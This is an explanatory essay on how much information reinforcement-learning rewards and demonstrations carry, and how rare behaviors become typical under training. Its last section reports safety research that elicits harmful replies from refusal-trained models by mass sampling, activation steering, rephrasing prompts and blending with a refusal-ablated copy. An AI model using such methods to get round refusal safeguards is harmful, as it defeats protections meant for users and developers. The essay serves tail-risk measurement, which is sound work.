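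Hints from easier, related tasks can shorten the search. Suppose a learner has n checks and a final guess to find the one correct answer among M equally likely candidates. Yueksel proves that to succeed with probability q, the learner needs outside information of at least the divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability (n+1)/M. Guaranteed success requires log₂(M/(n+1)) bits, so each well-chosen bit roughly halves the number of checks needed. With 1,048,576 candidates, 10 such bits reduce that number from 1,048,575 to 1,023. These results assume that the checks are always right. If a check is wrong at random 10 percent of the time, each verdict carries at most 0.53 bits.

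The lower bound applies only when the training process does not specify at the start what the trainer wants. It is an average over the M possible wishes, and M need not be related to p. In the earlier example with 1,024 styles, the rewards therefore had to supply only 10 bits, although the divergence was 20 bits. If the developers choose Latin in advance and write it into the prompt, the rewards need not supply any information.

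The trainer may also be more likely to want some behaviors than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the trainer wants Latin, with the remaining 50% split equally among the 1,023 other styles. Identifying the style with certainty then takes about 6 bits on average instead of 10. A training method can similarly favor some behaviors, moving the model toward them whatever the rewards are. When the trainer wants one of these behaviors, the rewards may carry very little or no information about it.

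Mathematical problems complicate the count further because, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the question already determines the answer. Once the question is known, the answer has zero Shannon entropy, so no reward can add information about it. A model may still be unable to compute the answer from the question. The bound applies to such problems only if we treat the training process as uncertain about which answer the check will accept, which is reasonable if the process can't solve the problem itself.

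Mao and colleagues also prove that rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about correctness, although training on them sometimes raised accuracy in their experiments. Testing N such runs and keeping the best one adds at most log₂ N bits, or 5 bits for 32 runs.

### Bits in a demonstration

Researchers call the example replies in supervised fine-tuning demonstrations. A demonstration y has a surprisal of log₂(1/π₀(y|x)) bits under the base policy. If y is an instance of a behavior B with probability p, the surprisal splits exactly into two parts:

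log₂(1/π₀(y|x)) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/π₀(y|x, B))

The first part is the surprisal of seeing the behavior, and the second is the surprisal of this particular instance given the behavior. In the earlier example, each Latin reply had a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so a demonstration carries 200 bits. Of these, 20 concern the choice of Latin and 180 the wording.

Wording usually accounts for an even larger share of the bits in long texts. According to Thinking Machines, language models' training texts typically have a surprisal of about 1 bit per token. At that rate, a demonstration of 1,000 tokens carries about 1,000 bits. The rate is a rule of thumb, unlike the split into two parts, and text that is unusual for the model has a higher surprisal.

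The wording bits can also change the model in unwanted ways. A model that learned to repeat one Latin reply word for word would diverge from the base policy by 200 bits, ten times the minimum for always answering in Latin. Varying the wording of the demonstrations reduces this problem because the choice of language is then one of the few things they share.

For a simplified case, *sft v rl* calculates exactly how much a demonstration reveals about what the trainer wants. A fraction α of all replies satisfies each possible wish, the trainer demonstrates one of the satisfactory replies at random, and every reply is equally likely to be demonstrated when averaged over the wishes. The demonstration then rules out all but a fraction α of the wishes, which supplies log₂(1/α) bits of information. If α is one half, that is 1 bit, the most a right-or-wrong reward can supply. If α is 2⁻²⁰, it is 20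 bits, about as much as a million right-or-wrong rewards supply at the same α.

Real demonstrations are more ambiguous than the case Donoway and colleagues describe, in which one label is enough to identify the rule. A Latin reply may also be short, formal and about Roman history, so one example isn't enough to tell which of these features the trainer cares about.

The comparison also assumes that the demonstration comes from someone else who already knows what a good reply looks like, which saves the developers from searching for one. If they have to find one among the model's own replies, they need about 1/α attempts and must check each one. Collecting successes this way yields no more information per attempt than reinforcement learning does.

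### The dispute over efficiency

These calculations underlie a public argument about how much reinforcement learning can do for language models. The argument gained attention in September 2025, when John Schulman published the Thinking Machines essay on small add-ons. He argued that supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens in an episode, while policy-gradient methods supply a roughly constant amount per episode. With thousands of tokens per episode, reinforcement learning would absorb about 1,000 times less information per token.

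Schulman supported the claim with a proof similar to the one for right-or-wrong rewards. It uses the advantage, which is a reply's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of other replies to the same prompt. An update carries at most as much information about the unknown reward function as the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take b distinguishable values, that entropy is at most log₂ b bits, regardless of the model's size.

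Schulman's totals are estimates. For example, he counted one bit for each of the 5.3 million episodes on which DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero reasoning model. Even a small add-on to the model can have more than 5.3 million adjustable parameters, so he predicted that training only the add-on could reproduce the result.

The ceiling is lower than one bit per episode when the model attempts the same question several times. If a question has only one correct answer, the rewards for K attempts can show at most which of the K answers was correct, or that none was. *sft v rl* shows that this limits the whole group to log₂(K+1) bits. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, so each group supplied at most 4.1 bits and the entire run at most about 1.4 million. Thinking Machines' run made 32 attempts at each problem, which lowers its ceiling from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

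Rewards on hard questions usually supply far less information than this ceiling. If a question has 100,000 equally likely answers and the model tries 32 different ones, the rewards supply 0.006 bits on average, compared with a ceiling of 5 bits.

We can also partly prove the link between few bits and small add-ons. If we fix the base model, the problems, the program and its random numbers, only the rewards can vary between runs. So 320,000 right-or-wrong rewards can lead to at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different final models, and 320,000 bits are enough to specify which one resulted. But only an experiment can show whether a particular kind of add-on can represent the change.

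Researchers on Twitter soon objected to the contrast between one bit and thousands. According to *sft v rl*, Ahmad Beirami argued that the relevant comparison for rare successes is between at most one bit for a reward and log₂(1/α) bits for a demonstration, neither of which includes the length of the reply. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a reward for a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than a reward for a common one. This is compatible with the ceiling, because a one-in-a-million success carries 20 bits when it happens, but the average over all attempts is 0.00002 bits.

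Susan Zhang pointed out that the one-bit limit results from giving a single right-or-wrong reward at the end. If a program marks each of T steps as right or wrong, the limit rises to T bits. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with finer rewards that fits this argument. A model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. With each of three random seeds, rewards that gave partial credit produced better results than a reward for exact matches only, even when success was measured by exact matches. The cause is uncertain, and the experiment used only one model and one training dataset.

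#### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, October 2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. He estimates that each token supplies up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training, when the model can only guess among roughly 100,000 possible tokens. This falls to about 3 bits as the model learns to predict text.

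Ord estimated the information per token in reinforcement learning by dividing one bit by the length of an episode. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a difficult mathematics competition, so the reward supplied less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guessed that an episode might take a million tokens for long software tasks. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

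Only the ceiling of one bit per episode is a theorem. The episode lengths are rough estimates, and the model doesn't necessarily learn all the bits available in pre-training. As a check, Ord estimated that GPT-4 had about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At around 30 bits per parameter, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave room for 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times as much as one bit per 10,000 tokens, so a weaker form of Ord's conclusion still holds for long episodes.

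Ord acknowledges that bits differ in value. The bits in a reward always concern the task, while some of those in pre-training concern details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He suggests that reinforcement learning can therefore teach a narrow skill in depth with so little information, but that it won't produce the broad improvements that came from pre-training. The count of bits alone doesn't establish this hypothesis.

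Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two uses of computing power. Ord found that matching the improvement from using 100 times as much computing power to run a model typically requires using 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. The benchmarks measure only performance, so they don't show that a shortage of information causes the difference.

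#### Bits per sample

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's post *RL is more information inefficient than you thought* compares how much information each sample supplies. For a question with a one-token answer, it plots the number of bits against the model's probability p of answering correctly, using log₂(1/p) for supervised learning and the binary entropy H(p) for reinforcement learning. The supervised curve is far higher when p is low, but above p = 0.5 reinforcement learning appears to supply more.

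Readers objected that the two curves measure different things. The first is the surprisal of one particular correct answer, while the second is an average over success and failure. A fair comparison would average both over which answer turns out to be correct. In one reader's example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers. On average, learning the correct answer supplies 1.49 bits, while guessing according to those probabilities and learning whether the guess was right supplies 0.91.

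The objection correctly rules out the reversal above p = 0.5. Anyone who knows the correct answer can tell whether a guess was right, so the reward can never carry more information about the answer than the answer itself. With only two possible answers, the reward and the answer supply the same amount. Patel's main point still holds at low success rates. With 2²⁰ equally likely answers, seeing the correct one supplies 20 bits, while checking a guess supplies 0.00002 bits.

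Patel also argued that the success rate p should be plotted on a logarithmic scale, on which reinforcement learning looks competitive only in a small region at the end of training. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. Several readers doubted this assumption, since known scaling laws describe a model's prediction loss, not its success rate. If going from 90 to 99 percent is as hard as reaching 90 percent, the region where rewards are informative takes up more of training.

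His practical advice depends less on the scale. Rewards are most informative when the model succeeds about half the time, so developers should choose tasks of that difficulty and make them harder as the model improves. Self-play in games does this automatically, because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50 percent.

#### Few bits about the right thing

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) accepts the count of bits but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. It notes that reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes within ten. It proposes that this is because every bit of reward concerns the task, while most bits in pre-training concern predicting words that don't matter for it. A few bits can then be enough if the base model is already close to the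 wanted behavior.

The Latin example supports this explanation. Only 20 of a demonstration's 200 bits are about the choice of language, so the total is a poor measure of how useful the demonstration is for teaching that choice. But rewards still supply little information when the success rate is low. Although all of that information is relevant, there is almost none before the first Latin reply.

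The essay reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful replies works less well than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning provides a training signal for every token, so it should work better if bits per token were what mattered. But the comparison doesn't show that a method with less information about the task can beat one with more. The model wrote the replies itself, so the only outside information is which of them succeeded. Reinforcement learning has that information too, and it also uses the failures, which fine-tuning discards.

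The author agrees with Patel that a model must succeed reasonably often before reinforcement learning can work. Developers can raise the success rate beforehand through mid-training, an intermediate stage of training on text that resembles the desired behavior. Older game-playing systems had to learn everything from rewards, which may explain why they needed millions of hours of play.

Suppose mid-training raises the probability of a behavior from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁷, or a little under 1 percent. The entropy limit on the information in each reward then rises from 0.00002 to 0.07 bits, and the average wait for the first success falls from about a million episodes to 128.

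## Why training takes longer than the count of bits suggests

The number of bits of selection needed to make a behavior typical grows only as log(1/p), where p is the behavior's initial probability per sample, but the average number of samples before it first appears grows as 1/p. A behavior that is a thousand times rarer needs about 10 more bits, but takes a thousand times as many samples to appear. Training can also be slow after the first success, because some update rules barely change the model while successes are rare.

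### The wait for a success

Because GRPO compares the replies to a prompt with one another, a group of N replies doesn't change the model if all of them fail or all of them succeed. If each reply succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

1 − pᴺ − (1−p)ᴺ

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how many replies a prompt needs. When p = 0.001, a group of 8 replies, a common size, has a 0.8 percent chance of changing the model. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 2,300 replies. In the Latin example, about one in 131,000 groups of 8 would contain a Latin reply, and a 90 percent chance of getting one would take 2.4 million replies.

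Li and colleagues measured how many replies were wasted in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with 8 replies to each problem. Early in training, the model failed all 8 attempts at up to about 95 percent of the problems. The share of replies that contributed to an update stayed below 60 percent and fell to about 20 percent by the thousandth iteration, partly because the model had begun to solve many problems on all 8 attempts.

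Some developers drop the problems on which a model always fails, but then the model can't learn from them. Li and colleagues instead kept the total number of replies fixed and moved replies from easy problems to hard ones, based on success rates from the previous pass through the data, so that some problems received 93 replies. The share of useful replies rose by 20 to 40 percent, and scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 4 points on average. Matching this with the same number of replies for every problem would have taken about twice the computing power. However, 93 replies have a 90 percent chance of including a success only if p is at least 0.024, and the chance falls to 9 percent at p = 0.001.

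The success rate also depends on the maximum reply length. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines the relative budget as this maximum divided by the average number of tokens the base policy needs to reach a correct solution. If the model needs 2,000 tokens on average, a limit of 1,000 gives a relative budget of 0.5.

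They prove how many samples are enough to guarantee an improvement, and the number depends on the relative budget:

- When the budget is far below 1, the number grows as p^(−3/2), where p is the chance of finding a solution within the limit. A hundredfold drop in p therefore raises it a thousandfold.
- When the budget is near 1, successes and failures are both common, and the number stays moderate.
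- When the budget is far above 1, each round of training improves the model less, and the number grows at least in proportion to the budget.

Wachi and colleagues used GRPO with various length limits to fine-tune two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, on math problems. Accuracy was negligible at small relative budgets, rose sharply near 1 and leveled off beyond about 1.5. Tight limits may also have lowered accuracy by cutting off correct solutions. The theory assumes that earlier solutions earn a larger reward. Wachi and colleagues leave open the ordinary case, in which a reply earns 0 or 1 at the end.

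### How fast the probability rises

Suppose we remove the search entirely and give the training process the exact success rate. It can still be slow. To see why, consider a model with a single adjustable number θ, the log-odds of the behavior, so that the behavior's current probability is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Training starts at q = p and raises θ at a speed equal to the slope of whatever it is trying to maximize.

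Plain policy-gradient training maximizes the average reward, which is q itself. The slope of q with respect to θ is q(1−q), or about one in a million when q is one in a million. The slow movement of θ is only half of the problem, because q also responds weakly to θ when it is small. The same factor therefore appears twice in the speed of q:

dq/dt = q²(1−q)²

Integrating from p to one half gives the time to even odds:

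1/p − 1/(1−p) + 2 ln((1−p)/p)

For small p, this is close to 1/p.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the speed of θ becomes √(q(1−q)) and the time to even odds is about 2/√p. If training maximizes ln q instead of q, the slope is 1−q, which is close to 1 when the behavior is rare, and the time to even odds is about ln(1/p) + 1.

The natural gradient corrects for how strongly the parameters affect the outputs. It divides the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in θ changes the distribution of replies. Here the Fisher information is q(1−q), so θ rises at a constant speed of 1 and training takes a time of ln((1−p)/p).

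| Update rule | Speed of θ | Approximate time to even odds | Time for p = 0.001 | Time for p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | q(1−q) | 1/p | 1,013 | 1,000,027 |
| Rewards divided by standard deviation | √(q(1−q)) | 2/√p | 63 | 2,000 |
| Gradient of ln q | 1−q | ln(1/p) + 1 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | ln(1/p) | 6.9 | 13.8 |

All four rules end at the same policy, with the same KL divergence from the base policy. The units of time are arbitrary. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is about 100 updates, and a higher learning rate shortens all the times by the same factor.

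The widely used optimizer Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so on a single prompt it would make up for much of the slowness of the plain rule. But when many prompts share the same weights, Adam can't rescale each prompt's contribution separately. Under the plain rule, a prompt with a success rate of one half influences the update 250,000 times as strongly as a prompt with a success rate of one in a million. Under the gradient of ln q, the prompt with the lower success rate has about twice as much influence as the other.

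In Mroueh's analysis of GRPO, each round instead finds the best possible policy under the KL penalty. If s is the success rate after one round, the odds of success after the next round are

base odds × exp(1/(b√(s(1−s) + c)))

where b is the penalty coefficient and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent is very large when successes are rare, so the success rate often jumps to nearly 1 within a few rounds.

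The success rate doesn't always settle at that level. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, b = 5 and c = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 35 percent after one round and 0.15 percent after the next. While successes are rare, the small standard deviation makes the rescaled reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. At 35 percent, the rescaled reward is much smaller, and the penalty brings the success rate back down. Mroueh's plots show instability at these settings, and the proof of convergence requires a large enough penalty and a starting point close to the final level.

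Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with groups of 16 replies. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent, but it hardly moved on questions where the base model had a measured success rate of zero. This fits the formula, since multiplying odds of zero by any factor gives zero. But the measurement used 50 replies to each question, and a model with a true success rate of a few percent could easily fail all 50.

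### Dividing by the number of successes

The table suggests that training should maximize ln q, but q is unknown when a program only draws samples. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues propose MaxRL, a method that approximates this objective.

The plain method adds up the directions of weight change that make the successful replies more probable, and divides by the number of replies, N. MaxRL divides by the number of successes, K. If one reply in a group of 1,000 succeeds, the plain method shrinks its direction a thousandfold, while MaxRL uses it at full strength. If no reply succeeds, neither method changes the model. (In practice, both also subtract a baseline to reduce noise.)

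The connection with ln q comes from a standard series:

ln q = −[(1−q) + (1−q)²/2 + (1−q)³/3 + …]

The chance that k attempts all fail is (1−q)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k. The gradient of ln q is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by K gives, on average, the first N terms. Drawing more replies therefore brings the objective closer to ln q, whereas in the plain method it only reduces the noise.

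Compared with the plain gradient, the first N terms multiply the pull of a prompt by

(1 − (1−q)ᴺ)/q

This factor is close to 1/q, the value for ln q, when q is well above 1/N, but only about N when q is well below 1/N. With a group of 1,024 replies, raising q from one in a million to even odds therefore takes about 990 units of time instead of about 1,000,000, compared with 14.8 units for the exact gradient of ln q.

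MaxRL also doesn't remove the need to sample many replies to find a rare success. If each unit of time is one update, 990 updates with 1,024 replies each use about a million replies. The plain method with one reply per update would use about as many, although its updates would be much noisier. MaxRL's gain comes from no longer diluting a rare success among the failures in its group.

GRPO has a similar limit. When a group of N replies contains one success, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies the plain update by about √N. For very rare behaviors, using groups of 16 makes GRPO about four times as fast as the plain method, and MaxRL sixteen times as fast. The times of 2/√p and ln(1/p) apply only if the success rate is known or the groups are large enough to estimate it, which takes many more than 1/p replies per group.

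Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could compute the exact gradient of ln q for comparison. The model had to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, so before training it succeeded about once in 1,000 guesses. With 1,024 guesses per image, plain reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress in 100,000 steps. MaxRL improved as the number of guesses rose from 16 to 128 to 1,024, and with enough guesses it closely followed training on the exact gradient. The two-outcome model predicts this pattern for p = 0.001, where the training time is 1,013 for plain reinforcement learning and 7.9 for the gradient of ln q.

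In the next experiment, a small model with about 3 million parameters learned to find paths through a million different mazes. Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of attempts at each maze from 4 to 128. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts than RLOO, a plain policy-gradient method, did with 128, and better with 16 attempts than GRPO did with 128.

The results were less one-sided when data was scarce. A model with 360 million parameters was trained for 50 passes through the same GSM8K problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL took longer to peak, overtaking them only after about 30 passes, but its peak was higher. It also kept pass@k above the base model's level for much of the training, while the other two methods lowered it sharply.

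Tajwar and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, with 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's. For large k, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in 7 of 8 comparisons. With a perfect check for correct answers, the models trained with GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as those trained with MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

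These comparisons support giving more weight to hard problems, but they can't confirm the growth rates in the table. With 16 attempts, MaxRL can increase the influence of a rare success at most sixteenfold, and a model with billions of shared parameters learns from many problems at once.

### The same logarithm in genetics

Population geneticists found a similar logarithm decades earlier. In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes for a favorable gene variant to replace the alternative in a population.

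In the simplest case, each organism carries one copy of the gene and passes it on unchanged. Let x be the frequency of the variant, and suppose that selection kills an extra fraction s of the organisms without it in each generation. The extra deaths are then s(1−x) of the population, and for small s the variant's frequency rises by about s·x(1−x). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 1/x deaths for each unit of increase in frequency. Adding these up from a starting frequency p to nearly 1 gives

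total deaths ≈ ln(1/p) × population size

The total number of deaths does not depend on the strength of selection s, because weak selection takes more generations but kills fewer organisms in each. For p = 10⁻⁶, the total is 13.8 times the population size. Haldane took about 30 times the population size as typical, after considering more complicated patterns of inheritance. At that total, if selection kills an extra 10 percent of the population each generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations.

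Motoo Kimura expressed the result in bits in *Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution* (1961). The probability that a variant with no effect on survival eventually takes over the population by chance equals its starting frequency, p. Selection that makes the takeover nearly certain therefore supplies log₂(1/p) bits.

The variant spreads according to the same equation as the natural gradient in the two-outcome model, with s as the learning rate, so the log-odds grow at a constant rate in both. The genetic version also shows how much search is needed, because a variant can have a frequency of one in a million only in a population of at least a million. Even in the smallest such population, selection takes 13.8 million deaths, or 13.8 times the population size. The logarithm gives the number of deaths per member of the population, and the population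 must have at least 1/p members.

### Behaviors made of several steps

Many rare behaviors consist of steps that are much less rare. Suppose a solution requires four steps in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability 1/32 if the earlier ones were right. The whole solution has a probability of (1/32)⁴ = 2⁻²⁰, so making it typical takes 20 bits, 5 for each step.

If the reward depends only on the whole solution, the first success takes about a million attempts on average. Suppose instead that the trainer can check each step, and that after one success the model gets that step right every time. Each of the four steps then takes 32 attempts on average, so the whole solution takes 128, about 8,000 times fewer. In general, for m equally difficult steps, the average number of attempts falls from 1/p to m × (1/p)^(1/m), while the number of bits stays the same.

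A trainer can sometimes get the same benefit without checking individual steps. If some easier problems need only the first step, others the first two, and so on, the model can learn from final answers alone, because each new kind of problem adds one unmastered step and takes about 32 attempts. Partial progress helps too. Doubling the success rate of every step makes the whole solution 16 times as likely, and raising each step's success rate to one half increases the chance of a whole solution from one in a million to one in 16.

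Checking each step doesn't work for a problem that gives no sign of partial success, such as a combination lock that opens only when all four numbers are right. The checks also add information that the final reward doesn't contain, and someone has to supply it. The arithmetic gives only the amount of selection needed to reach a behavior that requires many such steps, not whether the behavior was already latent in the base model.

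### What the base model has to provide

The calculations so far assume particular training methods. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in general, a cleverer method can't avoid the search either, at least if it can discover replies only by sampling them.

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between any reply's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base policy. For the policy that samples until it gets a Latin reply, the coefficient is 1/p, or 2²⁰, and its base-2 logarithm is the same 20 bits.

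Foster and colleagues construct problems in which one hidden reply earns a high reward. They show that an algorithm that can sample from the base policy, or from any policy it could train, must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible replies or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage coefficient. The second requirement stops growing at a level set by the KL penalty and the number of parameters. This is a worst-case result for a fixed prompt, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts such as adding "Reply in Latin" to the prompt, which makes the behavior common before any search begins.

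Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that draws many replies but obtains rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The number of samples it needs depends on the coverage coefficient, but the number of rewards doesn't. This matters when rewards are expensive, as when a human expert has to read each proof. The guarantee requires that a known set of numerical features describes every reply and that the best policy depends linearly on these features.

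Foster and colleagues also find a formal counterpart to learning one step at a time. If each step of the best policy is at most twice as likely as under the base policy, a whole reply of 20 steps can still be 2²⁰ times as likely. A second algorithm returns to partial replies and explores from there, and the computation it needs depends on the ratio for a single step, here 2, rather than on the ratio for the whole reply. Its proof needs stronger assumptions, including that the best policy has the same simple form at every step. The computation also grows as a polynomial with high powers, so they present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

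The coverage coefficient depends only on the worst reply. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a finer measure, the coverage profile. For a number of samples N, it is the chance that a reply drawn from a target policy is at least N times as probable under that policy as under the model. They prove that when best-of-n draws about N replies, its success rate falls short of the target policy's by an amount of the same order as the coverage profile at N.

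Models with the same average divergence can have different profiles. Suppose one model answers in Latin with probability 2⁻²⁰ on every prompt, and another does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰ on half of the prompts and 2⁻³⁰ on the rest. Making either model always answer in Latin takes an average divergence of at least 20 bits. With 2¹⁵ samples per prompt, however, the first model produces at least one Latin reply on about 3 percent of prompts, and the second on about half.

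Chen and colleagues then ask why pre-training produces good coverage. Their main theorem is that a model trained to predict the next token can cover its training distribution well even when its KL divergence from that distribution is large. The divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the text, but the bound on coverage does not depend directly on length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N the success of best-of-N followed coverage more closely than it followed the divergence.

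A model can have good coverage even when the divergence of the data distribution from the model is infinite. Suppose a biased coin lands heads so rarely that no heads appear in the training data, and the model learns a probability of zero for heads. The divergence is infinite because heads can still occur, but coverage is good because the model fails only on the tiny fraction of outcomes that are heads.

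The same example shows why good coverage of the training data doesn't guarantee that sampling can produce a rare behavior. If someone wants heads, no amount of sampling from this model will produce it. Chen and colleagues assume that the training distribution contains good replies at a reasonable rate, such as 10 percent. At that rate, a coverage failure of ε lowers the success rate by at most 10ε. If the rate of good replies is one in a million, the bound becomes a million times ε, which guarantees nothing unless ε is below one in a million.

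The theorem that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-n sampling. For GRPO and similar training methods, Chen and colleagues say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Mroueh's questions with a measured success rate of zero are consistent with that view. But GRPO updates weights that many prompts share, so progress on easier problems could raise the success rate on a problem the model has never solved.

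## How rare behaviors are in real models, and how far training moves them

Mroueh's success rate of zero over 50 replies is consistent with a true rate of a few percent or of practically nothing. If a behavior's true rate is p, the chance that n replies contain no instance of it is (1−p)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent when p = 1/n and about 90 percent when p is a tenth of that. After n failures in a row, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Ten thousand failures therefore show, at that confidence, that a behavior has at least about 11.7 bits of rarity, but they can't distinguish 12 bits from 100.

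Precise estimates take even more samples. The relative error of a rate p measured from n replies is about 1/√(np), so estimating p to within 10 percent takes about 100/p replies, or 105 million in the Latin example. However, a twofold error in p changes log₂(1/p) by only one bit, and a tenfold error changes it by 3.3 bits. We therefore only need to know p to within about an order of magnitude to predict the number of bits.

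### What ten thousand replies reveal

Safety tests often draw only one or a few replies to each question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 replies per question. They put 313 harmful questions to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests, and a judge model scored the replies. For comparison, they also generated one "greedy" reply to each question by always taking the most probable next token.

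| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B seemed to handle safely, the probability p of a harmful reply was low but high enough that one appeared within 10,000 draws.

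The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful reply for 63 percent of the questions even if the model never wrote one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge is better than that, since a false-alarm rate of only 2 in 100,000 would produce the 17.9 percent reported. But even at that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real instances of a behavior with p = 10⁻⁷, so estimates of very small p need an extremely reliable judge.

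### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates p without waiting for the behavior to appear in the base policy's own replies. A program draws replies from another policy μ, under which the behavior is common, and corrects for the difference:

p = average, over y drawn from μ, of [π₀(y|x)/μ(y|x)] × (1 if y is in B, otherwise 0)

Suppose μ answers in Latin half the time, and each Latin reply is 2¹⁹ times as probable under μ as under the base policy. Half the draws then contribute 2⁻¹⁹ each and the rest contribute zero, so the average is 2⁻²⁰.

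The ideal μ is the base policy conditioned on the behavior. Every draw from it contributes exactly p, so a single draw would be enough. Sampling from this policy is usually impractical, because it requires finding the rare replies that show the behavior. If the μ used instead rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply, the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues built their substitute by steering. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful examples, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model generated text. This made harmful replies more common. To keep the steered model close to the original, they mixed the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the questions.

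The method's estimates from 1,000 draws per question mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct draws. Across the tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

The smallest estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 direct draws. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of giving a harmful reply, or 37.5 bits of rarity. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, which can't be exactly right because the model gives every reply some probability.

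Angell and colleagues also had another model rewrite each question in 25 ways without trying to trick the system. The most harmful rewrite of the gender question raised the estimated probability for Phi-4 to 0.15 percent, or 9.4 bits. Choosing one of 25 rewrites takes at most 4.6 bits, but if the first estimate is right, it made the behavior about 28 bits less rare. A probability of harmful behavior therefore means almost nothing unless it is reported with the exact prompt.

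A less safe copy of a model can also help estimate how often the original complies with harmful requests. In the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used the open model Qwen 3 4B and a copy stripped of the internal direction associated with refusing. To choose each token, their program blends the two models' scores, giving weight α to the original and 1−α to the copy. They observed that once the rate of compliance with a harmful request drops below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵ for the original model.

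Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 replies. The method had to distinguish requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 replies from those it never complied with. It did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. But the test scored only how well the method ranked the requests. It doesn't measure the error in bits, because making every p a hundred times too large would leave the score unchanged.

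The method also beat importance sampling in this test. However, Pernice and Aranguri drew the importance samples directly from the modified copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to reduce the error. The straight line is only an empirical pattern, observed in one pair of models.

### Working outward from ordinary replies

Physicists have long estimated the probability of rare events, such as unusual arrangements of molecules, by sampling from a distribution tilted to make them more common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The rare events are stories with unusually high or low readability scores, which measure how old a reader must be to understand the text. Stories that only a university student could follow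 stand in for unwanted behavior.

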